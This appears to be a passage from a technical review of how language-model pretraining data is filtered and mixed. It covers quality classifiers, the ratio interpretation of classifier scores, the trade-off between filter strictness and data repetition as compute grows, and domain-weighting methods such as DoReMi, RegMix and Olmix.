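The last two thresholds are looser for science, education, technology and health, where good pages are often hard to read.

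Models with 7 billion parameters scored 67.34 on 11 benchmarks when trained on 350 billion tokens of GneissWeb and 64.61 when trained on the same amount of FineWeb, a gain of 2.73 points. On a longer list of 20 benchmarks, the gain was 1.75 points. The classifiers account for only part of the gain, because the GneissWeb recipe also removes repeated passages. In a separate test with 1.4-billion-parameter models, this deduplication alone added 1.4 points, and the full recipe added 2.14.

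The exact way of combining the signals seems to matter little. In smaller runs, the chosen rule scored 51.66, four alternatives scored between 51.06 and 51.29, and unfiltered FineWeb scored 50.74. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, DCLM-Baseline scored 61.36 and GneissWeb 58.40, but DCLM-Baseline is less than half the size of GneissWeb.

Nemotron-CC also combines classifiers. It ranks every page with each classifier and keeps the page's highest rank, so a high rank from one classifier is enough to give the page a high final rank. The corpus contains 4.4 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and another 1.9 trillion that a language model produced by rephrasing web pages.

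### Classifiers for other languages

CCNet's approach extends to any language with a reasonably large Wikipedia, but the classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu were built for English. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a separate classifier for each language. Their positive examples were instructions with answers, conversations with assistants, and exam questions, including translated questions from MMLU. The negative examples were random pages from FineWeb2. Their best classifier used a small neural network to score embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a model that covers 100 languages.

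The filter kept the top 10% of pages in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, where stricter filtering would have left too little text. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, the filtered data matched the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the training tokens. The scores were low, however. After the full 119 billion tokens, the French models scored 29.0% with filtering and 27.1% without, on a test where guessing gives 25%. A fastText version of the filter also beat the baseline and needed much less compute to run.

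A classifier trained on the whole mixture of positive examples did better than one trained on any single source. Training the classifier only on Include, an exam collection whose German part is mostly driving-licence questions, gave worse results than using no classifier.

### Why the score measures a ratio

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examine what a classifier of the GPT-3 or DCLM kind learns. Suppose developers train it on n reference documents and n web pages. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of drawing a document x from the reference set, and p_web(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. The training data will then contain, on average, n × p_ref(x) copies of x labelled "reference" and n × p_web(x) copies labelled "web". The most accurate score the classifier can give is the share of those copies that carry the first label:

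s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x), and writing r(x) for the ratio p_ref(x) / p_web(x), gives

s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x))

The score rises with r. If the training set contains more web pages than reference documents, every r is multiplied by the same constant, so the order of the pages doesn't change. A perplexity score from a Wikipedia model lacks the denominator in r, since it depends only on how probable the text is under that model. The formula also doesn't describe FineWeb-Edu's regression, which predicts ratings.

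A document can have a high ratio because it is common in the reference set or because it is very rare on the web. Imagine a reference set of clear answers to questions, and three kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Per million reference documents | Per million web pages | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer about unblocking a sink | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A rhyming riddle with its solution explained | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
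| A shop's list of garden hoses | 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The sink answer is a hundred times more typical of the reference set than the riddle, but the riddle scores higher because pages like it hardly exist outside that set. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter removes the shop page, as its designers wanted, but it also deletes the sink answer and keeps the less typical riddle.

Real classifiers only approximate this ratio and can produce odder results. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reproduced DCLM's classifier and examined its extreme scores. The top-ranked text, with a probability of 100%, was a short notice that the fashion label Pyer Moss had set aside $10,000 for medical supplies. The notice is neither an instruction nor an explanation. The paper also suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news as low quality, because the reference set contains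 questions and answers while the web sample contains many news articles.

### Filtering the reference set by accident

If a filter selects text that resembles its reference set, a model trained on that text should get better at predicting the set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters. They filtered RedPajama's web corpus using several reference sets, including OpenOrca (instructions and answers), KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web text), DCLM's mixture, a collection of mathematical web pages, and the questions from ARC-Easy. For each set, they trained models on smaller and smaller fractions of the highest-scoring text, always keeping enough to avoid repetition.

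Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally improved as the filter became stricter, although it fell with the strictest mathematical filter. With stricter filtering, loss on the reference set first fell and then rose for every set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

The loss has two parts:

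loss on the reference set = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ filtered web)

H is the entropy of the reference set, which the filter doesn't change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the filtered text is from the reference text. If the models have learned their training data well, a rising loss means stricter filtering moves the data away from the reference set.

The ratio explains why. A filter with threshold τ keeps web pages whose ratio is at least τ, in the proportions they have on the web. Since p_web(x) = p_ref(x) / r(x), the distribution of the kept text is

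p_kept(x) = p_ref(x) / (Z × r(x)) if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the reference distribution with new weights, and every kind of reference document with a ratio below τ has a weight of zero. In the example above, the filter has in effect deleted the sink answers from the reference set, although they make up 1% of it. A model trained on the remaining pages gets less practice at predicting them.

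To check this explanation, the team divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss on the top group fell steadily and their loss on the bottom group rose sharply. Averaging the losses of the ten groups gives the fall and rise seen for the whole set. The top groups were also closer to ARC-Easy in an embedding space. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top group improved its ARC-Easy score, but the same amount of training on the full KnowledgePile did not. The accidental filtering therefore seems to help, perhaps because the reference documents that most resemble ordinary web pages are often the weaker ones.

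Importance sampling is meant to select web pages in the same proportions as the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on its selections predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did, but scored lower on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy as the reference, matching the reference set closely also improved performance on ARC-Easy.

Nait Saada and colleagues argue that filtered web text can be better than the high-quality set used to train the classifier, even when that set is large. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web, treated that selection as a new high-quality set, and trained a second classifier on it. A model trained on the top 1% under the second classifier reached an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new high-quality set. But the new high-quality set was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment doesn't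 show that a filtered crawl beats a large supply of carefully edited books.

The classifiers also pick up features that have little to do with quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and a classifier trained on it gave higher scores to short pages. Removing the shortest OpenOrca documents did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the team also matched the lengths of the web pages used as negative examples.

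Finally, the team proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. Dataset A is "better conditioned" than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B does. This can happen when B is so noisy that learning from it directly is inefficient. When the team added noise by shuffling the tokens in some documents, training on cleaner versions usually improved prediction of the noisier ones. Classifier scores did not show this pattern. When the team divided the web into score bands, training on the middle bands worked better than training on the bottom 30% or the top 5%, even for predicting those extremes. They conclude that the filter works mainly by removing bad text and by bringing the training data closer to the benchmarks.

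### Does quality just mean resemblance to benchmarks?

That conclusion supports a common objection, which is that "quality" in this literature means little more than looking like an exam. The best reference set for raising ARC-Easy scores was ARC-Easy. Gowtham and colleagues found that BETR, a method that ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, gave an average score of 53.8, compared with 51.4 for DCLM's positive examples and 51.3 for a classifier trained on Llama's ratings. Different filters also win on different tests. Messmer and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter English models on four versions of the web and reported these accuracies, in percent:

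| Benchmark | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Messmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 58.8 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 30.3 | 34.7 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 59.3 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 76.2 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 8.2 |

FineWeb-Edu, whose prompt asked for school-level knowledge, has its largest lead in school science and does worse than FineWeb on everyday situations.

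The evidence is mostly against the objection that the filters raise benchmark scores by letting copies of the test questions into the training data. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag from DCLM-Baseline, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7, and the HellaSwag score rose from 77.9 to 78.4. The risk was greater for Messmer and colleagues, whose positive examples included MMLU questions. Deleting every page that shared a run of 13 words with an English benchmark lowered their MMLU score from 34.0% to 32.2%, which was still above FineWeb's 30.5% after the same treatment.

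A better defence of the filters is that benchmarks test things people want from a model, and that a filter can raise scores on a test it wasn't designed for. DCLM's positive examples come from a forum and an instruction collection, and they worked better than Wikipedia even on MMLU. But the average gains seem to come mostly from some of the benchmarks. GneissWeb gained an average of 2.73 points on 11 benchmarks and 1.75 on a set of 20 that includes them. If all 20 count equally, the average gain on the other nine is only about half a point. The tests may be part of the reason, because the team had left those nine off the shorter list for giving unstable or nearly flat scores with small models.

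A filter can improve a model on the tasks chosen to evaluate it and make it worse on others. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than one trained on FineWeb, but predicted Reddit, 4chan and African American English on Twitter worse. Such filtering affects whose writing a model learns from and may also change how often it produces toxic text, but average scores on knowledge tests don't show either effect.

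Adding toxic text to a classifier's negative examples, so that it filters for both quality and toxicity, can make it worse at judging quality. When Kim and colleagues added hate speech and profanity to the spam and tweets that trained their second model, the share of educational pages among the best-scoring 30% fell from 82% to 79%. They suggest that the abusive datasets were too unlike ordinary web pages to help the model recognise the much more common kinds of bad text.

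## How strict a quality filter should be as compute grows

A strict quality filter leaves better text but less of it, so a long training run has to repeat it. A run of 20 trillion tokens, about the length used for JoyAI-LLM Flash, would go through the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline more than five times. A filter that kept five times as much text would avoid almost all of this repetition, but much of the extra text would be worse. The best threshold depends on how quickly text loses value when it repeats and on how much compute the developer has for training.

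### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters on samples of C4, for up to 1,500 epochs (full passes through the dataset). In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters for 178 billion tokens each. One trained on text with no repetition, while the other trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher.

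They summarised the runs with a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth. If a dataset has U tokens and the model repeats it R times after the first pass, then

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Worth, as a multiple of the dataset's size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
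| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four epochs. Further repetition helps less and less, and after about 16 epochs it adds little.

The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because it assumes that extra epochs never do harm. A model that sees the same text too often can overfit, meaning that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of their repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same data. In their experiments, a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after roughly

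2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs. That is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute, and about ten at 300. Larger models also overfit a fixed dataset sooner. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

### Matching the filter to the budget

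Too strict a filter can do harm even when no data is repeated. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressively filtering Common Crawl lowered a GPT-like model's scores on many tasks. Gao suggested that this happens because a quality score only approximates what developers want, and selecting too hard for the score eventually works against that goal.

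In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) worked out how the best filtering threshold changes with compute. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A filter in the style of the LAION dataset kept the best tenth of the pairs. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better, because the other model had by then seen each filtered pair more than 30 times.

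Their scaling law starts from a standard formula for the error y after n samples:

y = a × n^b + d

Here d is the error that no amount of data removes, and b is a negative number that measures the data's usefulness. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. They assumed that b shrinks towards zero each time the data repeats:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves the usefulness. The best tenth of the pool started at −0.18, and the tier ranked between 30% and 40% started at −0.10. After four epochs, another pass through the best tenth was less useful than a first pass through the lower tier. By averaging the values of the tiers, the team could predict how a mixture would perform without training on it. For accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the best choice was the top 10% for up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for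 up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

The general pattern may apply to text, but the specific numbers don't. CLIP learns by comparing each image-text pair with other pairs, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons. A language model isn't trained on such comparisons, so it doesn't get this added benefit from a larger pool.

For text, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that strictly filtered data can still give better results than a larger, less filtered dataset, even when repeated for ten epochs. The paper compared DCLM-Baseline with the RefinedWeb-style text from which it was selected, which is ten times larger. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of the larger dataset at several compute budgets, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

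This required stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training and makes memorisation harder. With the usual setting, the largest model scored 48.9 on the DCLM team's 22-task scale after ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline. Doubling the weight decay raised the score to 52.3, compared with 55.0 for training on the same amount of DCLM-Baseline text without repeats.

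Fang and colleagues also tried repeating only the best documents, giving those with higher quality scores more copies, up to five. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on this data scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 when every selected document appeared about three times. The gain is small, but it shows that a developer can vary how often each document appears instead of choosing one cut-off for the whole corpus.

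They expected the result to reverse if text became much scarcer than compute. They thought repeating the larger dataset a few times would then probably beat repeating the smaller one many times.

### The unfiltered web with enough training

Mohri and colleagues tested that situation, and went further by including text with no filtering at all. They asked how low a dataset can push the loss if compute doesn't matter:

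best loss(D) = the minimum over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

where D is the dataset, M the number of parameters and N the length of training. They could not train repeatedly on all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool, so they took random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens and applied the filters to the samples. This kept the relative sizes of filtered and unfiltered text about the same as at full scale. Their models had 15 million, 80 million, 330 million, 1 billion or 7 billion parameters, and they tuned the weight decay to make repetition less harmful.

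The main experiment compared the smallest pool with five filtered versions of it. The stricter the filter, the more often a model had to repeat the text:

| Version of the pool | Tokens | Epochs in a run of 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 670 million | 15 |
| Stop-word filter | 338 million | 30 |
| Repetition filter | 304 million | 33 |
| English filter | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 87 million | 115 |
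| DCLM-Baseline | 14 million | 710 |

The unfiltered pool gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. In models with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking the first four filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. In models with 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five filtered versions if training continued long enough, and it did so earlier in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

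The 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline are very few for a model of that size, so the team repeated the test with 100 million. The unfiltered pool still did better than DCLM-Baseline. Some of the loosely filtered versions also did better, although they now had only two or three times as much text as DCLM-Baseline.

### Adding junk on purpose

The team then made the pool worse. In one experiment they added documents of random strings, drawn from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 "words" of three to eight letters. In another they added real web pages from outside the pool, with each page's words shuffled.

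Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the smallest model. The harm shrank as models grew, and at 330 million parameters the shuffled pages began to help. After about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the original pool except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. That mixture was still improving when the experiment ended. Larger models trained with random strings nearly matched those trained on the original pool, and a small amount of random text helped slightly.

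Shuffled pages still contain information. If a page states that Paris is the capital of France, "Paris" and "France" remain near each other after shuffling, so a model can learn that they are related. But the benefit of training on shuffled pages disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model has no earlier words it can use to tell whether the text is shuffled.

### The forecast for the whole of Common Crawl

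To estimate when the full DCLM pool would beat its filtered version, Mohri and colleagues measured the shortest training run with which an unfiltered sample of m tokens wins:

N*(M, m) = the smallest N for which loss(pool, M, N) < the minimum over N′ of loss(RefinedWeb version, M, N′)

The unfiltered pool counts as better once a model trained on it beats the best result that a model of the same size ever achieves on the filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model reached that point after about one epoch of the 670-million-token pool, three of a 2-billion-token pool and ten of a 10-billion-token pool, so making the pool 15 times larger increased the required training about 150-fold. Larger models needed fewer epochs. An 80-million-parameter model reached that point on the smallest pool but never on the largest.

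The team extrapolated these results twice, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four epochs. Both extrapolations put the crossing point for the 240-trillion-token pool at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about a million times the larger Olmo 3 model's training compute and, by the team's estimate, about 2,000 times that of the largest pretraining runs. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

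The two methods agree, but their agreement is less reassuring because they describe very different training runs. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of 10³⁰ operations over four epochs implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. With the same compute and 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and make about 42 passes through the pool, far more than the studies of repetition recommend.

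The forecast also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, and 10³⁰ operations is more than a billion times what the 1-billion-parameter model needed before unfiltered text beat filtered text on that sample. Some of the crossing points behind the forecast are themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped before unfiltered text had pulled ahead. The forecast compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, so it doesn't show when unfiltered text would beat a better filter.

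### Why large models might tolerate bad text

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn good and bad text separately, while a small one has to choose. They illustrate this with a simple linear model. The data contains several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and the model is a matrix of rank r, which means that it can represent at most r independent patterns. If the patterns in the data have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

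error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

The model's error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns that don't fit within its rank. Suppose good text has one pattern with a squared strength of 3, and junk has a separate pattern with a squared strength of 4. A rank-1 model minimises its error by learning the junk and ignoring the good text, so removing the junk would help it a great deal. A rank-2 model learns both patterns, so removing the junk doesn't help it. The formula assumes unlimited data, though, so it explains why junk might stop hurting but not why it would help.

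Text that contradicts good text is a different problem. If a model often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen, extra capacity won't give it the right answer. A second formula covers this case by treating each prediction as a vote among similar training examples. Let p be the share of votes for the correct answer, and suppose that a filter keeps a share c of the correct examples and a share w of the incorrect ones. Filtering then lowers the loss by

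−ln(p + (1 − p) × w/c)

If a filter keeps 50% of the correct examples and 10% of the incorrect ones, the gain is 0.51 when half the examples are correct before filtering, but only 0.08 when 90% are. A filter that keeps a larger share of the incorrect examples than of the correct ones increases the loss.

To find out how common contradictions are, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from four MMLU subjects and used GPT-5 mini to classify them. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages refuting it by more than ten to one in every subject. The check was small and covered subjects with rare, easily searched keywords, so false claims could still be common on other topics.

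### How much the experiments prove

Mohri and colleagues and Fang and colleagues studied different shortages, which is why their results may seem to contradict each other. In Fang's comparison, there was enough RefinedWeb-style text for the whole run, so compute was the main limit. In Mohri's, even the unfiltered text had to repeat many times. How strict a filter should be depends on compute relative to the amount of text available, so models with 1 billion parameters could be in the "high-compute" range of one study while models with 12.6 billion were in the low-compute range of the other.

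The formulas for repetition suggest why strict filters lose when text is scarce. Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition grows roughly in proportion to the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. If a filter keeps a tenth of a pool that a run was already repeating, the same run needs ten times as many epochs and has a tenth as many unique tokens per parameter, so this ratio rises at least a hundredfold. Much of the unfiltered pool's advantage may therefore come from the shortage of filtered text, and little from the bad pages themselves. The experiments with shuffled pages are better evidence that poor text has some value of its own.

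Another uncertainty is that Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, which may miss part of what a strict filter offers. Nait Saada and colleagues found that quality classifiers can raise benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting high-quality text. Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic educational text. Other teams had filtered or generated all three, so this choice doesn't obviously favour unfiltered data. On three easy question-answering benchmarks, Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same trends as in the loss, with much more noise. They did not test harder knowledge or reasoning tasks, for which models this small would be poorly suited.

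The full crawl has far more duplicates than these small samples, so a developer who trained on all of it would repeat some pages far more often than the number of epochs suggests. The team doesn't expect this to change the conclusion but can't rule it out from these experiments.

Jha, Li and colleagues tested the same trade-off with a fixed training budget in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (September 2026). When filtered and unfiltered text were repeated equally often, models trained on the filtered text did better. But one epoch of the unfiltered DCLM pool beat 32 epochs of DCLM-Baseline, a filtered set more than 40 times smaller. They think a filter of intermediate strictness would probably beat both. This supports loosening the filter as text runs out, but not necessarily removing it.

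Mohri and colleagues had tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for each token. Jha and colleagues also studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. At the smallest size, repeating data began to hurt mixture-of-experts models at four epochs and dense models at eight. Very small filtered datasets are therefore less attractive for mixture-of-experts models, but training these models for many epochs on the unfiltered web is also harder.

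Better filters could move the crossing point too. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) looks for useful pages in the lower tiers of web corpora by combining several ratings, including educational level, depth of reasoning and how long the information stays relevant. A developer could also keep nearly everything and sample the better text more often. Mohri and colleagues did not test this weighted sampling, so their finding that using no filter is best applies only to the choice between all the text and one of their five filtered versions. They still expect filtering to matter whenever compute is the bottleneck, as they forecast it is for current training runs on the full crawl.

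### Why this doesn't settle what to do with toxic text

Mohri and colleagues mention toxicity only when citing an earlier argument that toxic training data can make toxic behaviour easier to remove later. They didn't test a toxicity classifier, count the toxic pages in the pool or check what their models wrote in response to abusive prompts.

Their loss measurements wouldn't have revealed a problem with toxic text. C4's rules exclude pages with listed obscenities, FineWeb-Edu consists of pages rated as educational, and Cosmopedia is synthetic teaching material. A model could predict all three very well and still continue a racist forum post in the same style.

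The result weakens one argument for removing toxic text, that bad pages waste a model's capacity and make it less capable. If large models can learn from almost any text, a toxicity filter may not improve general ability, and a broad one may reduce it by deleting useful pages. But developers remove toxic text mostly because of what a model might write, and the team's explanation gives some reason for concern about that. If a large model learns bad text separately from good text, it has still learned the bad text and may write something like it when given a similar prompt.

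## Choosing how much of each domain to train on

A team can get more training text by loosening a quality filter or by taking more from other sources, such as code or scientific papers. It also has to decide how much of the training run each source should fill. These proportions affect what the model learns and determine how often text from small sources repeats.

### Weights and epochs

A data mixture gives each domain k a weight w_k, the share of training tokens that come from it. The weights add up to 1. If a run has T tokens and the domain contains N_k, then

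epochs of domain k = w_k × T / N_k

Suppose a team plans a run of 1 trillion tokens with three domains:

| Domain | Tokens available | Weight | Tokens used | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2 trillion | 80% | 800 billion | 0.4 |
| Code | 100 billion | 10% | 100 billion | 1 |
| Mathematics | 10 billion | 10% | 100 billion | 10 |

Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of the available text but 10% of the 1,000-billion-token run, so the model trains on all 10 billion tokens of it ten times. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, those 100 billion tokens are worth about 78 billion new ones. To stop at four passes, the team would have to limit mathematics to 40 billion tokens, or 4% of the run. As *LinMix* (2026) points out, a team can raise a domain far above its natural share only by repeating it.

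Researchers usually compare a proposed mixture with one of two simple baselines. The natural mixture weights each domain by its size, and the uniform mixture gives every domain the same weight.

### Dividing text into domains

Most teams define domains by source, because they already know where each file came from. But when *SampleMix* (2025) grouped the SlimPajama corpus by content, it found that the source-based domains overlapped substantially. Lowering the weight of one source therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of text on a subject, since similar documents may remain in another source.

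Classifiers can divide text by topic instead. WebOrganizer sorts pages into 24 topics and can also sort them by format, such as tutorials or news articles. The Olmo 3 team used only the topics and trained a small fastText classifier to assign them, partly on labels from larger language models. Ettinger and colleagues found that this classifier chose the reference label for 76% of 20,000 test pages. It did best on food and worst on social life, so a topic weight controls some subjects more precisely than others.

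### Weights set by hand

Developers of early large models chose the weight of each domain by hand. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-3 and Llama 2 as examples, and the creators of The Pile also decided how often to repeat each of its sources. This method needs only a list of sources and someone's judgment of their value, and it costs almost nothing. However, it is hard to tell how much the chosen weights help without also training a model on another mixture. Many developers still adjust their mixtures by hand, according to *Olmix* (2026), a blog post from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

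### DoReMi and the worst-case domain

DoReMi (2023) chooses weights by finding the domains on which a small model has the most left to learn. The method starts with a trained reference model and then trains a second small model, the proxy. During the proxy's training, it solves

minimise over the proxy's parameters, maximise over w: Σ w_k × (proxy loss on domain k − reference loss on domain k)

with each loss averaged per token. The difference in brackets is the excess loss. The maximisation moves weight to the domains with the highest excess loss, and the minimisation trains the proxy to do better on them.

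Using excess loss keeps the method from favouring text just because it is hard to predict. For example, if the proxy has a loss of 4.1 on chat logs, where the reference model has 4.0, and a loss of 2.0 on mathematics, where the reference has 1.5, the excess loss is 0.1 for chat logs and 0.5 for mathematics. Mathematics therefore has more room for improvement, even though its loss is lower. DoReMi multiplies each domain's weight by an exponential of its excess loss and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If both domains start at 50% and the step size is 1, the weight of mathematics rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0.1), or about 60%. The developers average the weights over the proxy's training run and use the resulting mixture to train the large model.

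DoReMi trains only two small models, but the training runs may have to be long. Yuan and colleagues found that the domain weights swing widely, because the proxy model sees each document only once and the losses are noisy. They write that the average weights often settle only after the proxy has read nearly the whole corpus. They rate DoReMi's compute use as very high and its performance as moderate, but they were proposing a competing method.

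A related method, DoGE, uses gradients, the directions in which training would move the model's parameters. As *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains, DoGE gives more weight to a domain if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on a chosen target domain. This makes it better suited to improving one particular skill than to avoiding poor performance on any single domain.

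### Predicting the best mixture from many small runs

RegMix treats the choice of mixture as a prediction problem. As *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes it, developers draw many random mixtures, train a tiny model on each, and record how well each model does. They then fit a regression to predict a model's performance from the domain weights in its mixture. They use the regression to score many mixtures they haven't tried, and train the large model on the one with the best predicted score.

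Data Mixing Laws uses the same approach but assumes a particular formula. In the version that the Olmix team adapted, the predicted result on task i is

f_i(w) = c_i + exp(A_i1 × w₁ + A_i2 × w₂ + … + A_im × w_m)

Here c_i is the part of the error that no mixture removes, and A_ij measures how much domain j affects the task. A negative A_ij means that more of domain j reduces the error. Suppose c_i is 0.5 and A_ij is −2 for code and 0 for all other text. The predicted error is 1.32 with 10% code, 1.05 with 30% and 0.87 with 50%. The first 20-point increase in code lowers the error by 0.27 and the second by 0.18. With m domains, each task has m + 1 unknowns, so the team needs at least m + 1 small runs.

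| Method | Small runs | Parameters in each small model | How it predicts results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 512 for 17 domains | 1 million | decision trees |
| Data Mixing Laws | 20 for 7 domains | 70 to 410 million | the formula above |
| Olmix | about 3 per domain | 30 million | the formula above, fitted separately for each task |

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared how these and other methods predict results, using 24 web topics. Each earlier team had reported that its own regression fitted well, and the number of runs explains some of the disagreement. One formula worked best with 25 runs, while RegMix's decision trees needed more than 118 to fit well. The log-linear formula from Data Mixing Laws fitted best from 75 runs upwards, and with 128 runs it also produced the best mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model.

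### Olmix and limits on repetition

The earlier regression methods in this comparison assumed an unlimited supply of every domain. Their regressions could therefore recommend a mixture that would repeat a scarce domain dozens of times in the full run. Olmix, which the Allen Institute developed while building Olmo 3, adds a limit. It chooses the weights that

minimise (1/n) × Σ f_i(w) + λ × KL(w ‖ natural mixture), subject to w_k ≤ r × N_k / T for every domain

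where n is the number of tasks and r is the largest number of epochs allowed. The KL term penalises mixtures that are far from the natural one. Chen and colleagues found that a moderate penalty, with λ = 0.05, gave better models than choosing the mixture with the best predicted score, because the predictions contain errors.

They measured results in bits per byte, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the correct answer. Setting the limit r to 4 in the final optimisation gave an average of 0.765 bits per byte. Applying the limit to the small runs as well raised the average to 0.786, probably because those runs then covered fewer kinds of mixture. Relaxing the limit also raised the weight of software development and lowered that of literature, which suggests that the limit had been shifting weight from scarcer text to literature.

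To test the whole method, Chen and colleagues started with a web corpus and changed the collection five times, ending with 64 domains of web pages, code, papers and mathematics. Models with 1 billion parameters scored 12.2% better when trained on 100 billion tokens of the resulting mixture than when trained on the natural mixture. Recalculating every weight after each change took 832 small runs.

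A version that takes less compute keeps the proportions among unchanged domains and treats them as one block. Suppose three domains have weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the team adds a fourth. It tests only how to divide training between the old block and the new domain. If the best split is 40% for the block and 60% for the new domain, the weights become 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. This version took 216 runs and improved the score by 11.6%. Another version, which also recalculated the weights of some unchanged domains, took 272 runs and improved it by 12.0%. The best mixture from that second version reached the natural mixture's final score in about a third as many training steps.

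These searches use little compute. At six operations per parameter per token, all 832 runs together take about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than one of the 1-billion-parameter test runs and under 0.05% of the compute for the larger Olmo 3 model. But the gain shrinks as the planned run gets longer. The main results assumed a full run of 1 trillion tokens. When the team planned for 6 trillion with the same four-epoch limit, the scarce domains could make up less of the mixture, and the improvement fell to about 7%.

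### Whether small-model results hold for large models

These methods assume that a mixture that is good for a small model is also good for a large one. Chen and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small and large models on the same mixtures. The rankings of mixtures by 30-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models had a correlation of about 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. For 1-million-parameter models, the size RegMix recommends, the correlation with the 1-billion-parameter ranking was only 0.73. But they found in RegMix's public code that the "1M" model was closer to 15 million parameters, a size that worked well in Chen and colleagues' tests.

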